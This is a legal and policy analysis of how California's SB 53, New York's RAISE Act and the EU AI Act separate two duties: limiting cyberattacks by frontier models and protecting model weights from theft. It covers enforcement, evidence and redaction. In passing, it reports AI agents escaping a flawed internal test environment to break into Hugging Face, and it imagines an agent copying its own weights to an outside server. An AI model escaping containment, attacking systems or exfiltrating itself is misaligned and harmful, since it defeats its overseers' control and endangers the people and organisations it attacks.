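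The revenue threshold is based on what companies can afford. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, explains that the two tiers put the stricter obligations on developers with more resources. Lawmakers had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns. But a small company's model can attack a hospital as well as a large company's model with the same abilities, and its weights are as useful to a thief.

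Governor Newsom had raised a similar objection to SB 1047, the stricter bill he vetoed. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027.

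New York adopted the same two thresholds, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's threshold is lower and has no revenue test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A developer that crosses this line must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the line. A company with modest revenue and a model trained on 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore normally have both cyber duties in Europe and neither in California. (Models that were already on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.)

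Computing power is a rough measure of danger. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the computing threshold within a few years. The threshold could also miss dangerous models, because they may come to need less computing power to train. Anthropic (2026) suggested in a policy proposal that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

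A threshold based only on hacking ability would suit the cyber-offence duty but not the model-security duty, because other dangerous abilities also make a model worth protecting.

Both laws mostly leave out people who adapt someone else's model. In the EU, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which apparently excludes computation by the original developer. A small firm that trained the refusals out of an open-weight model using little computation would therefore have neither duty, even though criminals could prefer its version.

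### What does "unreleased" mean?

SB 53's security item covers only "unreleased model weights". The law's definition of catastrophic risk is broader and includes risks from deployment (see section 2). A developer deploys a model when it lets third parties use, modify or copy it, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. A large developer must therefore consider, before publishing the weights, whether the model could carry out catastrophic attacks.

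Hosted models are harder to classify because SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased". The criminal in section 1 could use the company's model, but the weights stayed on the company's servers. If releasing a model means opening it to customers, the company could drop the weights from its security plan on launch day. If it means publishing the weights, the plan must cover them for as long as the company keeps them private.

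People often use "release" in the first sense, and SB 53 does too in one place. When a developer deploys a model, including a hosted one, it must publish a report that includes "the release date of the frontier model". The 2023 White House commitments also counted GPT-4 and Claude 2, which customers could use only as hosted services, among "currently released models". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that developers can release AI tools in "open-source or closed-source formats". A lawyer could therefore read the security item as covering only the weights of models that no customer can use yet.

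The item's wording favours the other reading. SB 53 defines "model weight" as a separate term, so "unreleased" most naturally describes the weights, and a company can release a model as a service without releasing its weights. The act also has a defined term for giving customers access, "deploy", so the legislature could have written "undeployed" if it had wanted the protection to end at launch. Although the White House commitments describe GPT-4 as a released model, they also call for companies to store weights securely to prevent their "unsanctioned release", which can only mean the weights getting out.

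The law's purpose supports the same reading. A model is often most attractive to the foreign officer after its launch, when its value is proven and more machines hold copies. It would be strange to require a plan for protecting the weights during training and then let the company abandon it as the risk grows. By its own terms, SB 53 "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which gives a court good reason to avoid that result. The Assembly committee's summary of the security item refers to "model weights" without the word "unreleased", so the committee probably didn't think that word excluded most commercial models.

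The EU code is also evidence of how specialists use the term. It requires developers to protect "unreleased model parameters" even "while in use", and its security commitment lasts until anyone can download them. The code doesn't bind a Californian court, but it was written to address the same problem only a few months before SB 53 became law.

The weights of a hosted model are therefore very probably unreleased, and a careful developer should treat them that way. Anthropic, for example, says its California framework covers how it protects "model weights", with no exception for models already on sale. The same question arises in New York, which copied the phrase.

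It is less clear whether the security duty covers copies that customers hold. Copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure is one of the Commission's examples of how a model can reach the EU market, according to the law firm Freshfields. Suppose a developer installs its model on a bank's servers under a contract that forbids the bank to pass it on. The EU code's security commitment would still apply, because the public can't download the model. In California, a lawyer could argue that the developer has released the weights to the bank. But a thief who copied them from the bank would still be making an unauthorised transfer, so the developer's plan should probably cover the bank's copy.

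A developer might also publish the weights of one version of a model but keep other versions private, such as one without refusal training.

### When the EU's security commitment ends

Commitment 6 of the EU code, the security commitment, lasts until the model's weights are available for public download or the developer has securely deleted them. A developer that withdraws a model from sale but keeps it in an archive must normally go on protecting it. The wording doesn't require the developer to publish the weights itself, so if a thief posted them publicly, the commitment would apparently end for that model. The developer might already have breached it, though, by letting the theft happen.

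A developer's duty to assess cyber offence doesn't end just because it publishes or deletes the model. The developer must keep monitoring a published model until it stops offering the model. The European Commission's text suggests methods such as watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse, which a developer can do even when it can't see what users ask the model. Deletion leaves much less to assess, because nobody can misuse a deleted model. But no rule in the code ends the assessment then, and the developer may still have to deal with an incident from before the deletion.

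The Commission's FAQ confirms that developers of open-source models with systemic risk must meet all the obligations for such models. By contrast, the US government's voluntary framework, which followed the June 2026 order, applies to proprietary models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and excludes open ones, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This exclusion would make more sense in a rule about theft than in a scheme that is mainly about attacks by models.

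### A better open model can end the duty to protect a private one

Commitment 6 also exempts models whose capabilities "are inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that the public can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when he can download a better one for free. As a result, a developer's security commitment for a model can end because a competitor makes a more capable one available for download.

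How soon this happens depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best private ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the overall lag at about four months in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks for two models. With a four-month lag, an open model would catch up with a leading private model launched on January 1 around May 1. The exemption would begin somewhat later, because the private model has to be inferior to the open one, not just equal to it.

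Strong security can take years to build (see section 4), but the commitment to protect a particular model might last only months. The investment is still useful because a leading developer will usually have a newer model to protect by the time that commitment ends. It might also keep the older model on the same servers and gain little from guarding it less well. The exemption matters most to a company that has stopped competing at the frontier but still sells an older model.

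Such a company may still have to guard against theft. The exemption is in the voluntary code, while Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity and has no such exemption. The company could reasonably argue that very little protection is adequate for a model that is worse than a free one. But it would still have commercial secrets to protect, and the Commission might want to see more than an empty security plan.

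The exemption doesn't affect the cyber-offence duty. A criminal may prefer a slightly weaker hosted model to a better open one because he can use the hosted model without powerful computers of his own. The company hosting it must therefore keep assessing this risk and maintaining its safeguards.

The code lightens the cyber-offence duty for some less capable models, but it uses a different comparison from the one for security. The developer must compare its model with a "safe reference model" whose risks it has good reason to consider acceptable and whose technical details it knows well. If the new model is "similarly safe or safer", the developer can skip outside evaluations and some reports, but it must still assess the risk of cyber offence. An open model that is very good at hacking could exempt a weaker private model from the security commitment, but it would be a poor choice as a safe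 reference model.

### Which capabilities does the exemption compare?

Commitment 6 doesn't specify a measure of capability. Suppose a private model is worse than an open one at mathematics, writing and most programming but better at finding flaws in software. If the exemption depends on overall ability, the private model might qualify, even though a thief who wants to attack hospitals would have a good reason to steal it.

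The better measure is every capability that could create a systemic risk, because the commitment's purpose is to keep the risks from theft acceptable. The private model would then lose its protection only after open models had overtaken it at hacking and in the other dangerous areas. It could lose protection even if it were still slightly better at writing poetry, because stealing it for that ability wouldn't create a systemic risk.

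The rules on "similarly safe or safer" models give some support to this reading, because they require tests of both general ability and abilities specific to the risk, and the new model must not score materially higher on any of them. It is also hard to see why the drafters would have wanted a model with exceptional hacking skills to lose its protection because of a low average score, although one could object that they knew how to require both kinds of test and chose not to in Commitment 6.

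If open models are four months behind overall but up to seven months behind on cyber tasks, a test of overall ability could end the security commitment up to three months too early. The size of this gap is uncertain because the two estimates may not be directly comparable and the cyber estimate covers only two models.

The exemption could also give inconsistent results for models with several versions. In the code's glossary, "model" means a single version for comparisons under Commitment 6, and versions can differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable refuses more cyber requests. If the versions were compared with their safeguards in place, an open model might score higher than Fable and lower than Mythos. The same weights would then be exempt as Fable but protected as Mythos. The developer should compare the version with the fewest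 safeguards, since a thief would get the same file from either.

### Models used only inside the company

A developer may use a powerful model in-house for months before selling it, or may never sell it at all. Its weights are unreleased on any reading of SB 53, so a large developer's framework must cover their protection. The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments, normally every three months. It doesn't have to publish a report on the model until it deploys it. (Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment.)

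EU law is less clear, because its obligations apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. According to the Commission's FAQ, this includes internal use if the model is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that runs a company's customer service might qualify, but one that only helps researchers in California plan experiments probably wouldn't.

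The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the obligations for a model covered by the Act apply from the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. A company that intends to sell its model in Europe therefore can't wait until launch to secure the weights or assess the model's hacking ability. It is less clear how the Act treats a model that the company never intends to sell. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

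### Four cases compared

The table assumes that each model exceeds both computing thresholds and that the developer has signed the EU code. The last column describes a compliance officer who treats the two duties as one.

| Case | California | EU | The officer's likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer with a hosted model | Both duties, if private weights count as unreleased | Both duties; only cyber-offence once a public model is more capable | She stops testing for attacks when the security exemption begins |
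| Large developer that publishes the weights | Both duties before publication, then only cyber-offence | Both duties before publication, then only cyber-offence | She closes the whole cyber file on publication day |
| Smaller developer with a hosted model | No framework for either duty, but a basic report and incident reports | Both duties, with less detailed reports if the company is small enough under EU rules; only cyber-offence once a public model is more capable | She sees stolen weights in the incident rules and assumes that California also requires a plan to protect them |
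| Large developer that uses a model only in-house | Both duties | Both duties if the internal use counts as placing the model on the market; otherwise probably neither | She plans for theft but not for attacks, because the model has no customers |

The mistake in the last row would be especially serious. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test, and one of the two models behind them had no customers yet.

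## What must a regulator prove under each duty?

An EU regulator has to show that a developer's protections were inadequate, while a California regulator mainly has to show that the developer broke its own published promises or misled people about them. In both places, proof that a developer broke one duty is usually weak evidence that it broke the other, so a regulator that alleges the wrong one can lose a case it should have won. By December 2026, authorities had opened investigations and California had sued OpenAI, but nobody appears to have announced a fine for breaching either duty.

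### Who can punish a developer

Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty in SB 53. Under the law, in AGORA's copy, a large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a statement that the law forbids, fails to report an incident, or doesn't comply with its own framework. The amount depends on how severe the violation is, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), an online copy of the codified law, has the same maximum.

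Summaries based on earlier drafts may give a maximum penalty of $10 million. Lawmakers cut this to $1 million and added an exception for false statements made in good faith, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Stanford Law School (2025) outlined a draft that required independent audits, but the final law does not require them.

SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the law sets no penalty if they don't. The state might use other laws against them, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. SB 53 also doesn't specify how to count violations. Suppose a framework requires two employees to approve every copy of the weights, and one manager approves thirty copies alone. The maximum penalty would be $1 million if that is one violation and $30 million if it is thirty.

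New York's attorney general and the new office in the Department of Financial Services can enforce the RAISE Act from January 1, 2027. When Governor Hochul signed the original bill, her office gave the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require annual independent audits from January 1, 2028, and these could give the state evidence that California would have to collect for itself.

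In the EU, the Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over frontier developers since August 2, 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request information, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German trade news report.

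Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that acted intentionally or negligently up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can also fine a company for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. The Commission could therefore fine a developer without proving that it broke either cyber duty.

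### What counts as evidence

A regulator's case under the duty to prevent attacks by AI models depends on what the model can do and how the developer limited it, while a case under the duty to protect the models depends on who could access the model's weights.

| | Cyber-offence case | Model-security case |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer knew | Results of hacking tests, including tests without safeguards | Findings of security audits and penetration tests; earlier alarms |
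| What it did | Tests of filters and refusals, misuse monitoring, account suspensions, release decisions | Access lists, logs of copying, encryption, staff checks |
| A likely defence | The tests showed no dangerous ability | No company could have kept out that attacker |

In the hospital case, the regulator would first want the criminal's conversation with the model, to see whether a reasonable filter should have stopped it. It would then compare that conversation with the tests the developer ran before launch. If the model had already produced working ransomware in those tests and the developer released it without filters, the regulator would have a strong case. If the model had shown little hacking ability, the regulator would have to prove that the tests were too weak, perhaps because the testers gave the model no hacking tools.

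A regulator needs its own testers to prove that. The Commission is building secure environments for examining the most advanced models, etailment reported. The AI Office had about 140 staff earlier in 2026, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission's work.

Those test environments will be of little use in a theft case. The regulator would need the company's logs and audit reports, and someone who can tell whether they are complete, because a skilled intruder may have deleted the relevant entries. The bribed engineer's copying may look like ordinary work unless the logs record who approved it.

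A successful attack or theft doesn't by itself prove that the developer breached its duty. Some harmful requests will get past any filter, and RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet stop the most capable states from stealing its models. In the EU, the regulator has to show that the protections were inadequate against the risks the developer should have planned for. If the developer signed the code of practice, this is probably easier to show for a theft than for an attack. The code sets default security measures but mentions filters only as an example, so a missing default measure is stronger evidence than a missing filter.

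Employees can supply evidence of either kind. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general and have reasonable cause to believe their employer has violated the law. An engineer who sees her manager approve copies alone could therefore report it before anything is stolen. The whistleblower section also defines critical safety incidents more broadly than the reporting rules do. It includes weight theft that results in property damage or loss, as well as death or injury, so people who guard the weights can qualify for protection more easily.

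The legislature removed contractors from these protections while amending the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The gap matters for both duties because developers often hire outsiders to test their networks and models. A penetration tester who finds a way to access the weights may know more about the flaw than any employee, but has less protection for reporting it.

### Broken promises and misleading statements

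California's attorney general only has to prove that a developer's security fell short of its framework, not that it was bad in general. A cyber-offence case can be equally simple. If a developer commits in its framework to having outside experts test every model's hacking ability before launch, the state only has to show that the developer launched a model without the test.

Vague promises are much harder to enforce, because a developer that promised "appropriate" safeguards against hacking can argue that almost any filter is appropriate. The state's best argument against a framework this vague would be that it doesn't really describe the developer's approach, and so isn't a "compliant document".

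A developer can also promise more than the law requires, as Anthropic did by having its Tier 1 cover help for human attackers. If Anthropic released a Tier 1 model without the mitigations its framework called for, the attorney general could argue that it had broken the framework. Anthropic might answer that SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so the extra promise isn't legally part of it. The attorney general's reading seems better, since Anthropic chose to put the promise in its framework, but no court appears to have decided the question.

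SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk fits the cyber-offence duty well. A developer would violate it by announcing that its model can't attack a power grid unaided when its own tests showed that it can. The ban on misleading statements about following a framework, which covers only large developers, is more useful for model security. If a large developer's framework promises that no one person can copy the model's weights alone, and the developer claims to meet that promise when a manager can in fact do so, the state doesn't need to show that the lapse could have caused a catastrophe. If a smaller developer made a similar claim, the state would have to connect the lapse to catastrophic risk, and even then SB 53 has no penalty for it.

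Neither ban covers statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Suppose a company truthfully reports that its model failed every hacking test, and researchers later get much better results from the model with new tools. The report understated the model's ability but was probably lawful. A statement about the number of approvals is easier to check, so a company would struggle to defend an error in it as an honest misjudgement.

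### How redaction can hide the proof

When a developer redacts its framework to protect its cybersecurity, it can hide the promise about model security that the state would want to enforce. For example, the published framework might require a minimum number of employees to approve each copy of the model, with the number blacked out. A journalist who learned that one manager had approved a copy alone couldn't tell whether the company had broken its promise.

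Redaction can also hide evidence about a model's hacking ability if a developer cites "cybersecurity" to remove test results. Cybersecurity is usually the wrong ground for removing them (see section 2), but if the developer's explanation is vague, outsiders may not be able to tell. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. If the developer redacts the changed passage, readers may learn little more than that something changed.

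The attorney general can get redacted information that the public can't. SB 53 requires developers to keep their unredacted frameworks but not to send them to the state routinely, and the attorney general can demand documents with an investigative subpoena. If he finds that a redaction was unnecessary, he can argue that the developer failed to publish a compliant document. But he needs a reason to investigate, and redaction makes it less likely that an outsider will give him one.

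Redaction is a smaller obstacle for the EU's regulator, the AI Office. In its guidance, the European Commission tells developers to submit their frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents through a confidential platform. The AI Office can therefore read how a developer stores its model weights without exposing those details to potential thieves.

### A theft with no attack

Suppose the bribed engineer copies the weights to the foreign officer's server, the officer uses them only to build a rival product, and nobody gets hurt. The regulator, alarmed that a model good at hacking was stolen, brings a case but alleges only that the developer failed to manage cyber offence.

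The developer produces its hacking tests, its thresholds, and records showing that its filters worked, which are all good evidence that it managed the risk of attacks by customers. The regulator's strongest evidence is a log showing that the engineer copied the weights without a second approval, but the log would not directly prove any claim the regulator has made.

In California, the attorney general could try to save the case by relying on the word "storage" in the definition of catastrophic risk (see section 2). He wouldn't need to wait for an attack, because the definition covers risks as well as harm. But he would have to show that careless storage created such a risk, which is difficult when the thief only wanted a rival product. He would also have to connect that risk to a mitigation in the framework that the developer didn't carry out.

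The simpler claim was that the developer broke the part of its framework on weight security. To prove it, the regulator would need little more than the framework and the log, and wouldn't have to show what the thief planned to do.

| Law | Why the cyber-offence claim fails | Claim that would have stood |
|---|---|---|
| California | The developer tested the model and applied the safeguards it had promised | It broke its framework's rules on weights, or lied about following them |
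| New York, from 2027 | Same reason | Same claim, or that the framework didn't describe weight security in detail |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Same reason | Probably the same claim, perhaps with an audit as evidence |
| EU | The developer assessed the risk, including the risk of theft, and limited it | Its cybersecurity protection was inadequate under Article 55(1)(d) |

The EU is an exception because its code treats poor security as a possible source of systemic risk. A developer that never considered theft when it assessed cyber offence may therefore have broken the duty on cyber offence as well as the duty on security. The Commission could prove this breach even if no attack had occurred, but Article 55(1)(d) would be a more direct basis for a case.

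If a developer's framework promised only weak protection and the developer provided it, a theft alone may not give California a good claim under SB 53. The same protection would probably be inadequate under EU law.

A plaintiff who chooses the wrong claim may lose only time, since courts often let plaintiffs amend their complaints. The Commission has to choose carefully before it requests information. A request under Article 91 must specify its legal basis and purpose, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the request covers only attacks by a model, the developer has little reason to hand over its access logs.

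### What the Commission asked for in August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about their security and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (August 26). Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, but this is probably wrong, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) also reported them on August 26.

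The French headline is ambiguous about which duty the requests concern, because *sécurité* can mean either safety or security. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the EU wanted to know whether developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models, and that the main point was to prevent people or AI from stealing them. She was describing the model-security duty, in terms very close to Article 55(1)(d).

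The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of models after release. Outside evaluators mainly test what a model can do. Monitoring could expose a customer who is preparing an attack, so it mostly belongs to the cyber-offence duty. The requests therefore covered both duties, though Virkkunen put theft first.

By October, officials and journalists were describing the same effort differently. According to Constantin, Virkkunen said the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The German news agency dpa wrote in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the AI Office had been checking since August whether large models carry out cyberattacks on their own. Someone who read only the dpa report would think the August requests were about attacks by models.

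The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on November 6, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, which happened in Europe, and which models were involved. These questions were mainly about attacks by escaped agents. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Her office was still analysing the answers to the first requests.

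If a case arises from a test, the Commission may also have to prove that the AI Act applied. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing itself. It would therefore need evidence that the model escaped and affected the EU market, as well as evidence about the developer's safeguards.

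### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he said developers must ensure that their models "do not perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", both in testing and in use. His statement sums up the cyber-offence duty well and is broader than SB 53, which mostly leaves out attacks that a model merely enables.

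He sued on November 16. His office alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The newspaper describes the legal theories as public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. Press accounts don't make clear whether the complaint also relies on SB 53. Neither theory depends on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. That helps the state because the damage to Hugging Face was far below a billion dollars.

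The state's allegations against OpenAI are about attacks, although the full title of its press release, California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), calls the events "Cybersecurity Incidents", which could describe a theft. To prove the allegations, Bonta will need evidence of what OpenAI knew about its models' hacking ability and about the weaknesses of the test environment. Logs showing who could open the weights store would add little, since there is no sign that anyone took the weights. The suit also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), so OpenAI's public statements will be evidence too.

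Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. No American authority seems to have brought a case over the theft of a frontier model's weights.

### Drafting rules that are easier to enforce

Lawmakers could start by defining "cyber-offence risk" as the risk that a model carries out a cyberattack or materially helps someone else to do so. They could define "model security" as the protection of the weights, and the systems that store or run them, from unauthorised access, copying or alteration. A statute could then use "cybersecurity" only when it names what needs protection. California's redaction rule already refers to "the frontier developer's cybersecurity", and it could add that redacting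 the results of hacking tests needs a different justification.

Some cases, such as sandboxes, would be hard to classify under the definitions. The law should let a developer count a sandbox under both headings if it serves both purposes.

Incident rules need separate categories for a confirmed theft of weights and for an attack by a model. The theft category shouldn't require an injury, because the state can do more about a stolen model before someone uses it. California could take a smaller step by copying the property-loss wording from its whistleblower section into the reporting rules, but lawyers might still argue about whether a developer that keeps the original weights has lost any property. The EU could split its five-day category in two without changing the deadline. An agent that attacks a company and copies its own weights to an outside server would then fall into both categories,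 and a single form with two boxes would avoid duplicate reports.

Audits should end in two opinions, one on how the developer manages attacks by its models and one on how it protects the weights. Illinois could adopt this practice before its audits begin in 2028. Each opinion should list its evidence, so that good results on refusals and filters can't make up for a missing security review. With separate opinions, two specialist teams may each assume that the other has considered what a thief could do with the model. The auditor could avoid this by including a theft in the scenarios for the first opinion and using the findings of the second to estimate how likely theft is.

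When a developer loses a model that is good at hacking, regulators can use existing laws to investigate compliance with both duties from the start. They can ask for the test results and the access logs in the same request.
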